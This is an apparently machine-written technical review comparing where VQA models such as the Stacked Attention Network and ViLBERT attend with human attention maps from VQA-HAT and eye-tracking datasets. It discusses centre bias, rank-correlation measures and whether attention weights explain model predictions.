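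These disagreements also occur with real maps. *GLIMPSE* scored the raw attention of Qwen2.5-VL, a large vision-language model, against VQA-HAT. At the 5% of locations that people used most, the model's attention was about half a standard deviation (0.485) above its own average, which shows some tendency to attend to the places that mattered most to people. Yet its rank correlation over the whole image was only 0.015. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), the image on which GPT-4o and people agree best depends on the measure. One image has the highest Pearson correlation, and another has the highest AUC and the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence.

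Some papers report several measures side by side. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, uses five. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) showed that no single map can do well on all the common measures, because each rewards a different kind of map. Its solution is to have a model predict the probability that people look at each point, then derive the best map for each measure from that prediction. Models then rank consistently across measures. This works for models built to predict gaze, but the attention weights of a VQA model are not predictions of where people look, so there is no obvious way to derive these maps from them.

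## The first comparisons found weak agreement

Das and colleagues scored two VQA models against the human maps in VQA-HAT, the Stacked Attention Network and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network. The latter led the public VQA Challenge when they submitted their paper. It produces a separate attention map over the image for each of three levels of the question (single words, phrases and the whole question). Reich and colleagues point out that attention scores become harder to interpret as a model gains attention layers. This model already has that problem because no single map represents all of its attention, so Das and colleagues scored all three.

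They also scored random maps, maps from other people, and maps from a saliency model that receives the picture but no question. The table gives average rank correlations with the human maps. The last column covers only human maps that are not biased toward the middle of the picture.

| Map | Question used | All 1,374 pairs | Non-central human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.000 | Not reported |
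| Co-attention, words | Yes | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| Stacked Attention Network | Yes | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Co-attention, phrases | Yes | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Co-attention, whole question | Yes | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Blob in the centre | No | 0.458 | Not reported |
| Saliency model | No | 0.497 | -0.063 |
| Another person | Yes | 0.623 | Not reported |

Both VQA models' attention maps matched human maps better than chance, but the best one reached only 42% of the level of agreement between people. The saliency model reached 80% without using the questions.

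The averages have standard errors of only about 0.004, but scores for individual pairs vary much more. Over 1,374 pairs, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one pair in six scored below 0.1 and another one in six above 0.4. The best co-attention map scored only 0.015 higher on average than the Stacked Attention Network, although the co-attention model was also more accurate.

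### Why a model without the question did best

The saliency model had the advantage of being trained on human gaze data. In *Learning to Predict Where Humans Look* (2009), Judd, Ehinger and colleagues recorded the gaze of 15 viewers who looked at 1,003 photographs for three seconds each, with no question to answer. They then trained a classifier to distinguish places people looked at from places they did not. Its inputs include colour, contrast, the output of detectors for faces, people and cars, and each point's distance from the centre of the picture.

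Distance from the centre of the picture matters a great deal. In the gaze data, 40% of fixations fell within the central 11% of the picture and 70% within the central 25%. A version of the model that used only this distance did as well as a version that used everything else.

The human maps in VQA-HAT favour the centre too. Das and colleagues suggest this is because people wrote the VQA questions while looking at the photographs and tended to ask about prominent objects in the middle. A blob in the centre of every picture had a rank correlation of 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the saliency maps. The saliency maps are therefore mostly a central blob, and the blob alone achieves most of their correlation with the human maps.

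A partial correlation gives an idea of what is left once the blob is taken out of both maps. Treating the published averages as if they came from a single picture, the result for the saliency model is

$$\frac{0.497 - 0.458 \times 0.877}{\sqrt{(1-0.458^2)(1-0.877^2)}} \approx 0.22$$

The same calculation for two people gives 0.52. This estimate is rough because averages over many pictures do not behave exactly like the numbers for one. The results suggest that the saliency model picks up something besides the centre, perhaps faces and people, but much less than people share with one another. The calculation cannot be done for the VQA models because Das and colleagues do not report how closely those models' maps match the blob.

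People also look at many of the same places whatever the question is. For *Attention in Reasoning* (2022), 20 people wore a headset with an eye tracker and looked at photographs for three seconds to answer questions about them. The pooled gaze maps for two questions about the same photograph had a rank correlation of 0.709. A model can therefore predict much of a person's map by finding whatever draws attention under most questions. The correlation fell from 0.678 in the first second to 0.439 in the third, as people turned to the objects they had been asked about.

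The figure for VQA-HAT is probably lower than 0.709, because gaze includes a first look around the scene, which began at the centre in this experiment, while VQA-HAT workers got their first impression from the blurred picture before they touched the mouse. The same tendency would still help a saliency model.

The VQA models had none of these advantages, since they were trained only to give right answers. The Stacked Attention Network's formula also has no term for a cell's position, so the network cannot easily learn to favour the middle. Scoring below a central blob on this measure is a less serious failure than it sounds, because the blob cannot answer questions.

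### Leaving out the central maps

To remove the effect of centre bias, Das and colleagues dropped every human map that had a positive rank correlation with the blob and scored the models on the rest. The saliency model's score fell to -0.063, and the best VQA map overtook it with 0.114. They concluded that, without centre bias, VQA attention matches human attention better than saliency that ignores the question.

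The selection largely explains this result. The saliency maps are close to the blob, and every human map left in the comparison has a correlation of zero or less with the blob, so a saliency map could hardly agree with them. The selection also discards the pairs in which the evidence was in the middle of the picture, so the comparison leaves out any cases where a VQA model correctly attended there.

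The reduced set is small and may be noisy. The paper does not give its size, but the standard errors rose from 0.004 to between 0.009 and 0.012. If the spread of the scores stayed the same, roughly 150 to 270 pairs remained, or 11% to 20% of the total. If a careless worker sharpened random spots, about half of the resulting maps would stay in the reduced set, so careless maps probably make up a larger share of it than of the full set. Without a human ceiling for the reduced set, it is hard to say whether 0.114 is a poor score or a fair one.

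The score is still more than nine standard errors above zero on maps where favouring the middle cannot raise it, so some of the best model's agreement with people must come from the content of the picture. The score does not show whether any of the agreement comes from the question. One could test this by asking the model a different question about the same picture and checking whether its map then matched the original human map less well, but Das and colleagues report no such test.

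The other three VQA maps scored between 0.038 and 0.062. The word-level map moved from last place to second, although the differences among these three are within the margin of error.

### Maps from a model with no attention

In 2016, *Towards Transparent AI Systems* also compared attribution maps with VQA-HAT, using a model that has no attention layer. One network encodes the image, another encodes the question, and a classifier picks an answer from the combined encodings.

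The researchers used a 16 by 16 grid for the occlusion maps. Guided backpropagation estimates the effect of a small change in each pixel by working backwards through the network and discarding negative values, which makes the map sharper. Before comparing the maps with human ones, the researchers took absolute values, so a region that lowered the probability of the answer counted as much as one that raised it.

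On the same 1,374 pairs, occlusion scored 0.173 and guided backpropagation 0.292. Selvaraju and colleagues then got 0.136 with Grad-CAM maps of the same model. Both papers present the positive scores as a sign that a VQA model can pick out relevant regions without an attention layer. That may be true, but a mild bias toward the center of the image could also produce scores this size, and neither paper compares its maps with a central blob.

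The three scores are for one model answering one set of questions, so the differences between them come from how each map was drawn. The gap between Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation is more than eight times the gap between the best and worst attention maps in the table. Guided backpropagation scored higher than every attention map, although it was applied to a model without attention.

Guided backpropagation's high score may have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that the method still outlined a bird after they had randomised the network's weights. They also noticed that its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. People tend to sharpen objects, and objects have edges, so an edge detector might also agree with people fairly well, but *Towards Transparent AI Systems* does not include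 one as a baseline.

The objections to guided backpropagation remain unsettled. It passes a later version of the randomisation test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), in which researchers combine several objects in one picture to control where the relevant one is.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared both gradient methods with occlusion maps for an image classifier on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM therefore followed the classifier's behaviour more closely, even though it agreed less with people in VQA. The tasks differ, and occlusion is only one way to measure what a model uses, but the results illustrate that a map that looks plausible to people may not accurately show what the model uses.

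*Towards Transparent AI Systems* also used occlusion to predict, without human attention maps, whether a model's answer was right. The predictions were based on how often covering part of the input changed the answer, and they were correct 72% of the time.

### What a score of 0.264 can hide

Das and colleagues took the low correlations to mean that VQA models do not seem to look at the same regions as people, but the scores alone do not show this. A model's map can have a low rank correlation with a human map over the whole picture and still agree closely with it on the part that matters.

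Suppose a model ranks a person's top 19 cells, about a tenth of the picture, in exactly the same order as the person, and puts the other 177 cells in an unrelated order below them. The formula derived earlier for tied cells also applies here, with $m = 177$:

$$E[\rho] = 1 - \frac{177(177^2-1)}{196(196^2-1)} \approx 0.264$$

This is the score of the best VQA map. A model could get it by highlighting everything that a person used and differing only on the background, or by agreeing loosely across the image but missing the racket. Das and colleagues do not report how often the top cells of the two maps coincided, which would have helped distinguish these cases.

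Ties do not explain all of the low scores either, since they also lower the agreement between two people, which was still 0.623.

### Whether models should match people's maps

A VQA-HAT worker has to spend effort on every region, while a model receives the whole picture in focus, so they need not reach an answer by the same route. *Attention in Reasoning* includes a question about whether a girl in jeans has a bag to her left. A person finds the girl first and then checks to her left. In that study, people's gaze moved through the objects roughly in the order the question required, while the models' attention went straight to the objects needed near the end. A model's map of the bag alone would disagree with a person's map of the girl and the bag, even though the model may have used information about the girl from a cell with little weight.

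The study also scored attention maps by how much attention fell on the objects that each step of a question refers to. GQA, the source of the questions, records these objects, so the standard does not depend on human gaze or mouse movements. Across eight kinds of step, people's average scores ranged from 2.2 to 4.0. Models that attend to region proposals scored between 1.0 and 3.2. Models that attend to a grid, as the Stacked Attention Network does, scored between -0.17 and 0.73.

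This supports Das and colleagues fairly strongly. If the low correlations on VQA-HAT came only from oddities of unblurring or rank correlation, grid attention should have done much better on a test that involves neither. The models and dataset were different, but the simplest explanation is that grid attention often missed the relevant objects.

A mismatch between human and model attention can also show that a model reached a right answer for a bad reason, which accuracy alone would not reveal. In one example from *Attention in Reasoning*, a model correctly answered whether someone wore glasses while attending to the wrong boys, who happened not to be wearing any either.

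### Whether attention weights show what a model uses

A model whose attention weights lie in the wrong place may still base its answer on something else. The main argument about this concerned text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a passage in both directions and then attend to its words. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with more attention should matter more to the output, and moving the attention to other words should change the output.

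To test the first expectation, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's correlation, which, like Spearman's, compares two rankings and runs from -1 to 1. On film reviews, the attention weights had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with the effect of deletion. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was higher, at about 0.65.

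To test the second expectation, they used a network that had judged a review negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the attention weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, and found a set that shifted attention to "was". A reader shown that map would get a very different idea of why the network judged the review negative.

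Jain and Wallace think the problem arises when the network reads the text. By the time it assigns its weights, the vector for "was" may already contain information about "waste", so a weight on one word is weak evidence of which word mattered. They acknowledge several limits of their study. Irrelevant words may add noise to the correlations, much as empty background does in VQA, and gradients and deletion are not a ground truth.

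Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered attention weights. A trained network computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, breaks that link and allows almost any result. They also argued that attention can be one explanation of an output without being the only one.

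Their own tests gave mixed results. On some datasets, networks with all their attention weights fixed to be equal did nearly as well as normal ones (0.934 against 0.942 on telling hockey posts from baseball posts, where 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that such tasks cannot settle the question, because attention is hardly needed for them. On film reviews, they trained a whole network that kept the original's accuracy while attending quite differently. But when they gave the two sets of weights to a simpler network that processed each word in isolation, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. The original attention had evidently picked out useful words, even though another network could make the same predictions without it.

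The two sides ended up disagreeing less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter urged caution in looking to attention weights for the one faithful explanation of a prediction, but said the weights can still be useful as a plausible explanation. A low score on VQA-HAT is therefore some evidence about which regions a model relied on, but not proof.

The Stacked Attention Network is probably closer to the simple text network than to the complex one, because each cell's vector mostly describes its own patch and some of the surroundings. Still, text networks are only indirect evidence about VQA, and researchers have since run similar tests on VQA models directly.

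In *Attention in Reasoning*, replacing a trained model's attention with random weights lowered its accuracy by 7.39 points, and putting the weights on the objects relevant to the question raised it by 8.00 points. So the weights affect the answers, at least in this model, which used region proposals. The connection looks weaker for grid attention, where the correlation between how well the weights covered the relevant objects and how well the model answered ranged from -0.17 to 0.27, depending on the kind of step.

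In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the region with the most attention and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. In 40% of cases on VQA v2.0, the model became more confident. Softmax weights are always positive, so they cannot distinguish a region that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced these cases to 6%.

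A region that counts against the answer still influences the model, so this result does not mean the model ignored it. Human maps have the same limitation, since a worker may sharpen a region to rule something out. A person and a model can thus agree on a region but use it in opposite ways. Selvaraju (2019) notes in *Taking a HINT* that a model can also attend to the right region and still base its answer on patterns in the language.

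In newer models, a cell's position is a less reliable guide to what it contains, because many layers have already mixed information from across the picture. *Where To Look?* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Across 100 examples, an image patch's effect on the score correlated at only 0.062 with how much the patch overlapped the object described in the text. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports no significant correlation between how much attention a head gives to the image and how important that head is to the output.

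Other recent results are more favourable to attention. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) finds that 13.1% of the attention between image patches involves regions relevant to the question when the answer is correct, compared with 4.2% when it is incorrect. This does not show that well-placed attention causes correct answers, since an easy question could produce both.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a more direct test, on a model with a component built to find the relevant regions. Masking the regions this component attended to cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Attention can evidently be a good guide to what a model uses, but this has to be tested for each model. Das and colleagues did not mask the regions their two models attended to, so their results do not show whether the models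 relied on those regions.

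## A transformer model agreed more closely, and what drove the agreement

The 2016 comparisons did not show whether any of the agreement between models and people came from the question. Sikarwar and Kreiman tested this on ViLBERT, a 2019 model whose maps match the VQA-HAT maps much better than the earlier models' maps do. They scrambled the question, deleted words from it, and swapped it for another one, and measured how far the agreement fell each time.

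### From region proposals to a map

In *ViLBERT*, Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019) joined two transformers, one for the question and one for the image. A transformer is a network that takes a list of items, such as the words of a sentence, and in each layer updates every item with a weighted mix of the others. The image network receives region proposals instead of a grid. These are boxes drawn by an object detector trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had boxed and labelled the objects. Each box enters the model as a vector describing its contents and position. Before training ViLBERT on VQA, Lu and colleagues trained it on about 3.1 million captioned images from the web to fill in hidden words and regions and to judge whether a caption belonged to an image.

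Six co-attention layers connect the two networks. In each of them, every word $w$ of the question has a vector $q_w$, every box $i$ has a vector $k_i$, and the weight that the word gives to the box is

$$a_{wi} = \frac{e^{q_w \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q_w \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This is the same softmax as in the Stacked Attention Network, except that each word now has its own set of weights, which add up to 1 over the boxes. Each layer also has eight heads, and each head computes its own version of all these weights.

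To get a single map per layer, Sikarwar and Kreiman averaged the weights over the eight heads and then over the words of the question. Suppose the question is "What colour is the racket?" and there are 36 boxes. If "racket" gives 0.9 of its weight to the box around the racket, and the other four words spread theirs evenly, the racket's box gets an average of 0.20 and every other box about 0.02. The average is much flatter than the weights for "racket" alone, but the racket's box still ranks highest, and rank correlation depends only on the order.

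Finally, they applied each box's weight to the pixels inside it and shrank the result to 14 by 14 cells, which gave six maps for each question, one per layer.

The paper does not explain what happens where boxes overlap. If the weights simply add up, the middle of the picture gains an advantage that has nothing to do with attention. (The following is a derivation, not a published finding.) Suppose the edges of a box fall at random places. A point that lies a fraction $x$ of the way across the picture and $y$ of the way down is then inside the box with probability

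$$4x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$$

A random box has a 25% chance of covering the centre of the image and less than a 1% chance of covering a point near a corner, 5% in from both edges. With 36 boxes of equal weight, about nine would cover the centre and usually none would cover the corner point, so the map would be a central blob even though the model favoured no box. Real detectors put boxes around objects, which photographers tend to place in the middle, so the real effect could well be stronger. Dividing each weight by the size of its box, as in *VQA-MHUG*, should weaken the effect because large boxes cause much of it, but Sikarwar and Kreiman do not mention doing this.

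### How good 0.434 is

On the 1,374 validation pairs of VQA-HAT, ViLBERT's maps had an average rank correlation of 0.434 with the human maps. Sikarwar and Kreiman put the human ceiling at 0.618, within the margin of error of Das and colleagues' 0.623. ViLBERT reached 70% of the ceiling, compared with 42% for the best map of 2016.

The scores of individual pairs vary widely. The standard error of 0.006 implies a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one pair in six scored above 0.65, higher than the usual agreement between two people, and another one in six scored below 0.21. The paper does not report which layer or how many boxes produced the 0.434. If it is the best of several combinations, it slightly overstates the agreement.

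Sikarwar and Kreiman compare ViLBERT with random maps, the 2016 models and people, but not with the central blob (0.458) or the saliency model (0.497), which both scored higher than ViLBERT. Unlike the Stacked Attention Network, ViLBERT receives the coordinates of every box and can learn to favour the middle of the image, so some of the improvement since 2016 may come from a centre bias that the older models lacked. Sikarwar and Kreiman could have tested this by repeating the comparison with non-central human maps, but did not.

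The differences between layers are better evidence that attention matters. Agreement rose from the first layer to the fourth and then stayed about level. The boxes and the method for drawing the map are the same in all six layers, so the geometry of the boxes cannot explain the rise. Agreement was already well above chance in the first layer, where the question has had little influence yet. Sikarwar and Kreiman attribute this to the questions, most of which ask about prominent objects that a detector would box anyway.

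### Scrambling the question

In the first experiment, Sikarwar and Kreiman took ViLBERT, which had trained on normal questions, and tested it on questions whose words they had put in random order. Accuracy on the VQA-HAT pairs fell from 76.57% to 60.2%, but agreement with the human maps hardly changed in any layer. For one picture, the correlation with the human map was 0.548 for "What color is the floor?" and 0.556 for the scrambled "Is color floor what the?" ViLBERT correctly answered "brown" both times.

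This is the clearest case so far in which accuracy and agreement did not change together, because the model, the pictures and the way of drawing maps all stayed the same. The loss of word order could explain this. To answer "Is the man taller than the woman?", a model has to find two people, and the words "man" and "woman" are enough for that in any order, but their order determines which person the question describes as taller. A model without that order can attend to both people and still give the wrong answer. Attention to the right region may well be necessary for many questions, but it was not sufficient here.

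Sikarwar and Kreiman conclude that keywords drive attention, not the meaning of the question. The experiment doesn't fully support ruling out meaning, because scrambling a question keeps the meaning of each word and removes only what the order adds. Many VQA questions lose little when scrambled because they are about a single object and its colour or type. The paper opens with a harder example, about the shirt of the person behind the referee. Scrambling that question removes the information about who is behind whom, so a set of such questions might give a different result.

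Averaging over words may also hide some changes. If scrambling made the word "cup" attend to a book and "book" attend to a cup, the average would stay the same. The researchers compared the maps from before and after scrambling only with the human map, not with each other. Two maps can differ and still agree equally well with a third, so attention may have changed more than the scores suggest.

### Asking about something else

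In their second experiment, Sikarwar and Kreiman ran a test that was missing in 2016. They paired each picture with a randomly chosen question and compared ViLBERT's attention map with the human map for the original question. If the model's attention did not depend on the question, the agreement would stay the same.

The correlation fell considerably in layers 3 to 6, so part of ViLBERT's agreement with people depends on being asked the same question. For the picture with the brown floor, it fell from 0.548 to 0.02 when the question was "Is this singles or doubles?", but that drop was larger than average. Over all pairs, the agreement stayed well above chance, was about the same in every layer, and was still higher than the 2016 models achieved with the right question.

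The best of those scored 0.264, which is 61% of 0.434. More than half of ViLBERT's agreement with people therefore seems to require only the picture. Some of this is expected, because people's maps for two questions about the same photograph have a lot in common. Some of it may come from the boxes, which cover objects and cluster in the middle. A map that gave every box the same weight would show how much the boxes contribute, but the paper does not include one.

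ViLBERT's higher score therefore does not by itself show that it uses questions better than the 2016 models did. Nobody ran the same test on those models, so we don't know how much of their scores depended on the question. If half of the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network's 0.264 did, for example, its question-dependent part would be about 0.13, compared with at most about 0.17 for ViLBERT. That would be an improvement, but a much smaller one than the overall scores suggest.

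Accuracy in this experiment dropped to 10.8%, but the figure means little because the researchers scored ViLBERT's answers to random questions against the original questions. They marked "singles" as wrong because the original question was about the colour of the floor, although ViLBERT may have correctly answered the question it received. According to Goyal and colleagues, answering "yes" to everything scores 27.38% on the original validation questions. A model that answers a colour question with a number, because the random question asked for one, will naturally score lower.

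### Deleting nouns

To find out which words matter, Sikarwar and Kreiman deleted one part of speech at a time from the questions. For example, deleting the noun turns "what is the girl holding?" into "what is the holding?" For each part of speech, they averaged the scores only over questions that contained it, and they used 36 boxes throughout.

Deleting nouns reduced agreement the most, followed by deleting prepositions and pronouns. Deleting verbs, adjectives, determiners or words like "who" and "where" made little difference. This fits the scrambling result, since scrambling keeps all the nouns. A noun such as "girl" identifies which box the model should pick, and ViLBERT's training on captions included millions of examples of nouns paired with pictures of the things they name.

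The effect of prepositions is a little surprising if only keywords matter. Sikarwar and Kreiman suggest that a word like "behind" sometimes directs attention to the place where the object should be. A scrambled question still contains the word but doesn't indicate what is behind what. "Behind" may instead make the model give more weight to the background, whatever the sentence, and the averages can't show which explanation is right.

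The comparison between parts of speech is also uneven. Each score comes from a different set of questions, and a question may contain two nouns but only one preposition, so deleting the nouns removes more of it. The ranking therefore shows which deletion does the most damage, not necessarily which single word matters most. The paper also gives no accuracies for these shortened questions, so it is unknown whether deleting the nouns hurt the answers more than scrambling did.

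### More boxes to choose from

ViLBERT can attend only to the boxes it receives. If no box fits the part of the picture that matters, such as a logo on a player's shirt, the closest it can get is the box around the whole player. Sikarwar and Kreiman called the boxes a bottleneck and tested this by using more of them.

ViLBERT answered 76.57% of the VQA-HAT questions correctly with 36 boxes, 79.39% with 72, and 80.83% with 108. Its agreement with the human maps also rose in layers 3 to 6. The likely reason, shown in one of the printed examples, is that the detector proposes several boxes of different sizes and shapes for the same object, and one of the extra boxes fits the object better.

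The extra agreement with more boxes probably comes from attention that fits the evidence better. More boxes also cover more of the picture and leave fewer cells of the map empty, which could by itself raise the correlation. But this should happen in all six layers, and Sikarwar and Kreiman report the improvement only for the later ones, where the question has more influence.

In this experiment, accuracy and agreement rose together within a single model, which is better support for a link between them than a comparison of different models. It does not show that one causes the other. An additional box gives the model a better target for its attention but also new information about the picture, and that information alone could improve the answers. The scrambling experiment is another reason for caution, because it changed accuracy four times as much as the extra boxes did but barely affected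 agreement.

### Do more accurate models agree more with people?

Das and colleagues were the first to suggest, from their two models, that attention maps come closer to people's as accuracy rises, and they hoped that others would use their dataset to check the pattern on later models. Sikarwar and Kreiman added ViLBERT and stated the pattern as a finding, under the heading "Better performing VQA models show higher correlation with human attention maps". These are the numbers behind it:

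| Model | Accuracy on test questions | Version of VQA | Input | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 58.9% | Original | Grid | 0.249 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network | 62.1% | Original | Grid | 0.246, 0.256 and 0.264 (three maps) |
| ViLBERT | 70.92% | v2.0 | Region proposals | 0.434 |

With only three models, the expected order would appear by chance one time in six even if accuracy and agreement were unrelated.

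Even this order depends on which of the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network's maps is used. Its map for single words agreed with human attention slightly less than the map from the less accurate Stacked Attention Network. The difference is within the margin of error, so it does not show a reversal. But the step from 58.9% to 62.1% accuracy supports the trend only if a different map is used, so nearly all the evidence for the trend comes from ViLBERT.

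Between the two 2016 models, each additional point of accuracy came with at most 0.005 of correlation, but between the better of them and ViLBERT, each point came with 0.019, about four times as much. Accuracy alone does not obviously explain this increase, so something else probably changed as well. ViLBERT has a different architecture, had trained on millions of captions, and takes its boxes from a detector trained on objects that people had labelled. Its maps are made by averaging attention over heads and words and colouring in the boxes, whereas the older maps are the models' own weights on a grid. Any of these differences could raise the correlation without improving the answers. Later eye-tracking work also includes a model with grid input that does not fit the trend.

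The accuracies do not come from the same questions either. ViLBERT's 70.92% is for VQA v2.0, which is harder than the original dataset. When Goyal and colleagues retrained the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network for v2.0, it scored 54.57% on the new validation questions, compared with 57.09% on the old ones. ViLBERT's lead in accuracy would therefore be larger than the table shows if the models were tested on the same dataset. The order of the models would not change, but the jump in correlation would look slightly less steep relative to the gain in accuracy.

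A fairer test would change the accuracy and keep everything else the same. Lu and colleagues have already trained suitable versions of ViLBERT. On a smaller set of v2.0 test questions, the normal version scored 70.55%, a version with two co-attention layers instead of six 69.92%, and one that skipped the captions 68.93%. Sikarwar and Kreiman's method could produce a map for each. The differences in accuracy are small, so the result might not be decisive, but the comparison would at least separate the effect of the captions from that of the boxes.

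One could also compare questions within one model, to check whether ViLBERT's map is closer to the human one when its answer is right. Sikarwar and Kreiman raise this question at the start of their paper and had 1,374 pairs to answer it with, but they report the comparison between models instead. Their appendix shows that both right and wrong answers occur with maps close to the human one and with maps far from it, but not how common each of the four combinations is.

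### Whether ViLBERT had trained on the same pictures

The human maps in these comparisons belong to validation questions, which a model should not see during training. Sikarwar and Kreiman do not say what data their copy of ViLBERT was trained on, but documents from ViLBERT's developers suggest that it was trained on nearly all of these questions and their answers.

Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, trained the same kind of model on twelve datasets and listed the size of each. For VQA v2.0 they give 123,287 images, the sum of the 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images. They also give 655,111 training questions. The two sets together contain 658,111, so the researchers apparently trained on all but 3,000 questions. *ViLBERT_beta*, the code that accompanies the original ViLBERT, is consistent with this. Its instructions for testing the VQA model use a held-out part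 of the validation set called "minval", which would be of little use if the model had not trained on any of the validation set.

VQA v2.0 includes the original question-image pairs, so the VQA-HAT pairs are still in its validation set. If the 3,000 questions were randomly selected from that set, 98.6% of the validation questions were in the training data, and only about 19 of the 1,374 pairs were new to ViLBERT. The paper on the twelve datasets also describes a "clean" version of the training data, which excludes images from the test sets but not from the validation set.

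The accuracies support the same conclusion. ViLBERT scored 70.92% on test questions it had never seen and 76.57% on the VQA-HAT pairs. With 108 boxes it scored 80.83%, slightly more than the 80.0% people scored with sharp photographs in Das and colleagues' pilot study. The VQA-HAT questions all come from the easier original dataset, which could explain part of the gap between ViLBERT's first two scores. But judging by the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, the easier dataset accounts for about 2.5 points, less than half of that gap.

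None of this affects the 70.92%, and ViLBERT cannot have memorised the human maps, which were not part of its training. But training had adjusted its attention to answer these same questions correctly, so its agreement with people may be lower on new pictures. The accuracy in the scrambling experiment is even harder to interpret. A model that has memorised a picture and a few words of the question may still produce the right answer when the words are out of order, in which case scrambling would lower accuracy by more than 16 points on questions it had not seen. Das and colleagues also do not state what their two models were trained on, so it is unclear whether ViLBERT had an advantage over them. To find out, someone would have to train ViLBERT on the training set alone and score its maps again.

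## Eye-tracking studies of people and models answering the same questions

The VQA-HAT maps come from people who already knew the answer and used a mouse to unblur the picture. With an eye tracker, people can instead look for the answer themselves in a sharp picture while a camera follows their eyes. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AiR-D, the first eye-tracking dataset for VQA. A larger one, *VQA-MHUG*, followed in 2021. It shares some questions with VQA-HAT, so researchers can use it to check directly how well unblurring substitutes for gaze.

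### Gaze on the question and on the picture

Sood, Kögel and colleagues built VQA-MHUG by tracking the eyes of 49 people as they answered questions from the validation set of VQA v2.0. Each participant read a question, then looked at the picture and gave an answer, with no time limit. The dataset contains gaze data from three people for each of 3,990 question-image pairs. It was the first to include gaze on the question text as well as on the picture.

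The team looked for questions that are easy for people but hard for models, and spread them over 12 types, such as counting, naming colours and reading signs. They rated difficulty by running two VQA models, MFB and MCAN. They later compared these and other models with people, so the questions may be a little harder for those two than for the others.

Eyes move in jumps, and the pauses between jumps are called fixations. Sood and colleagues turned each fixation into a soft blob with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, on pictures up to 26 degrees wide. They then averaged the three viewers' maps into one.

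To check that the maps contained what people needed to answer the questions, the researchers took 300 of the pictures, masked everything outside the areas people had looked at, and gave them to two new participants. The new participants scored 62.43%, compared with 63.87% for the people who had seen the full pictures. With so few answers, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.4 points, so the maps seem to leave out little that matters. As with the similar check on VQA-HAT, this does not show that everything in the maps was useful. A comparison with pictures that showed only the middle would have made the test stronger, since gaze tends towards the middle regardless of the question.

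### How close unblurring comes to gaze

VQA-MHUG shares 410 question-image pairs with VQA-HAT. It shares none with AiR-D, so Sood and colleagues showed their participants 195 extra questions from that dataset. The table gives average rank correlations. Participants in SALICON, the mouse-tracking dataset, had no question to answer.

| Human maps | Method | Question | Correlation with VQA-MHUG gaze | Correlation with a central blob |
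|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other VQA-MHUG viewers | Gaze | Same | 0.769 | 0.473 |
| AiR-D | Gaze | Same | 0.710 | 0.523 |
| SALICON | Mouse | None | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse | Same | 0.612 | 0.339 |

The two gaze datasets agree well, even though one was collected with a headset and a three-second limit and the other with a desktop tracker and no time limit. Maps made by unblurring agree less well with gaze, at about 80% of the level of agreement between two VQA-MHUG viewers.

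Much of this shortfall is probably noise. Two VQA-HAT workers agree with each other at only 0.623, so an unblurring map is about as close to a stranger's gaze as it is to another unblurring map. A standard correction estimates how well two kinds of map would agree if each were free of individual noise, by dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of their internal agreements:

$$\frac{0.612}{\sqrt{0.769 \times 0.623}} \approx 0.88$$

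This is a rough estimate, because the 0.623 comes from all 1,374 validation pairs, not just the 410 shared ones. But it suggests that the regions people select by hand are mostly the ones they look at, and that a single VQA-HAT map records those regions poorly.

It is odd that SALICON, which involved no question, agrees with gaze slightly better than VQA-HAT does. One reason is that each SALICON map pools about 60 people, which removes most of the noise. Another is the centre of the picture. Removing the central blob from both sides with a partial correlation, as in the earlier estimate for the saliency model, leaves about 0.53 for SALICON, 0.55 for VQA-HAT and 0.70 for two VQA-MHUG viewers. So SALICON's small lead disappears. (Sood and colleagues write that their gaze data is more central than both mouse datasets, but by their own figures SALICON is very slightly more central.)

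Sood and colleagues also report, from looking at examples, that both mouse datasets seem to mark too large an area as relevant. In *Saliency Revisited*, Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) measured the differences in more detail, using 700 photographs with gaze data from 15 people and mouse movements from at least 86 Mechanical Turk workers, none of whom had a question to answer. Compared with gaze, the mouse maps gave too little weight to writing and to faces that show emotion, and too much to things one could taste, smell or handle. Viewers spent more time looking at faces than at moving objects, while mouse users spent more time on the moving objects. The gaze and mouse data differed most on the background.

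Even the pooled mouse map of 90 workers predicted gaze less well than the map of the 15 viewers, although the comparison favours the viewers because the target was their own gaze.

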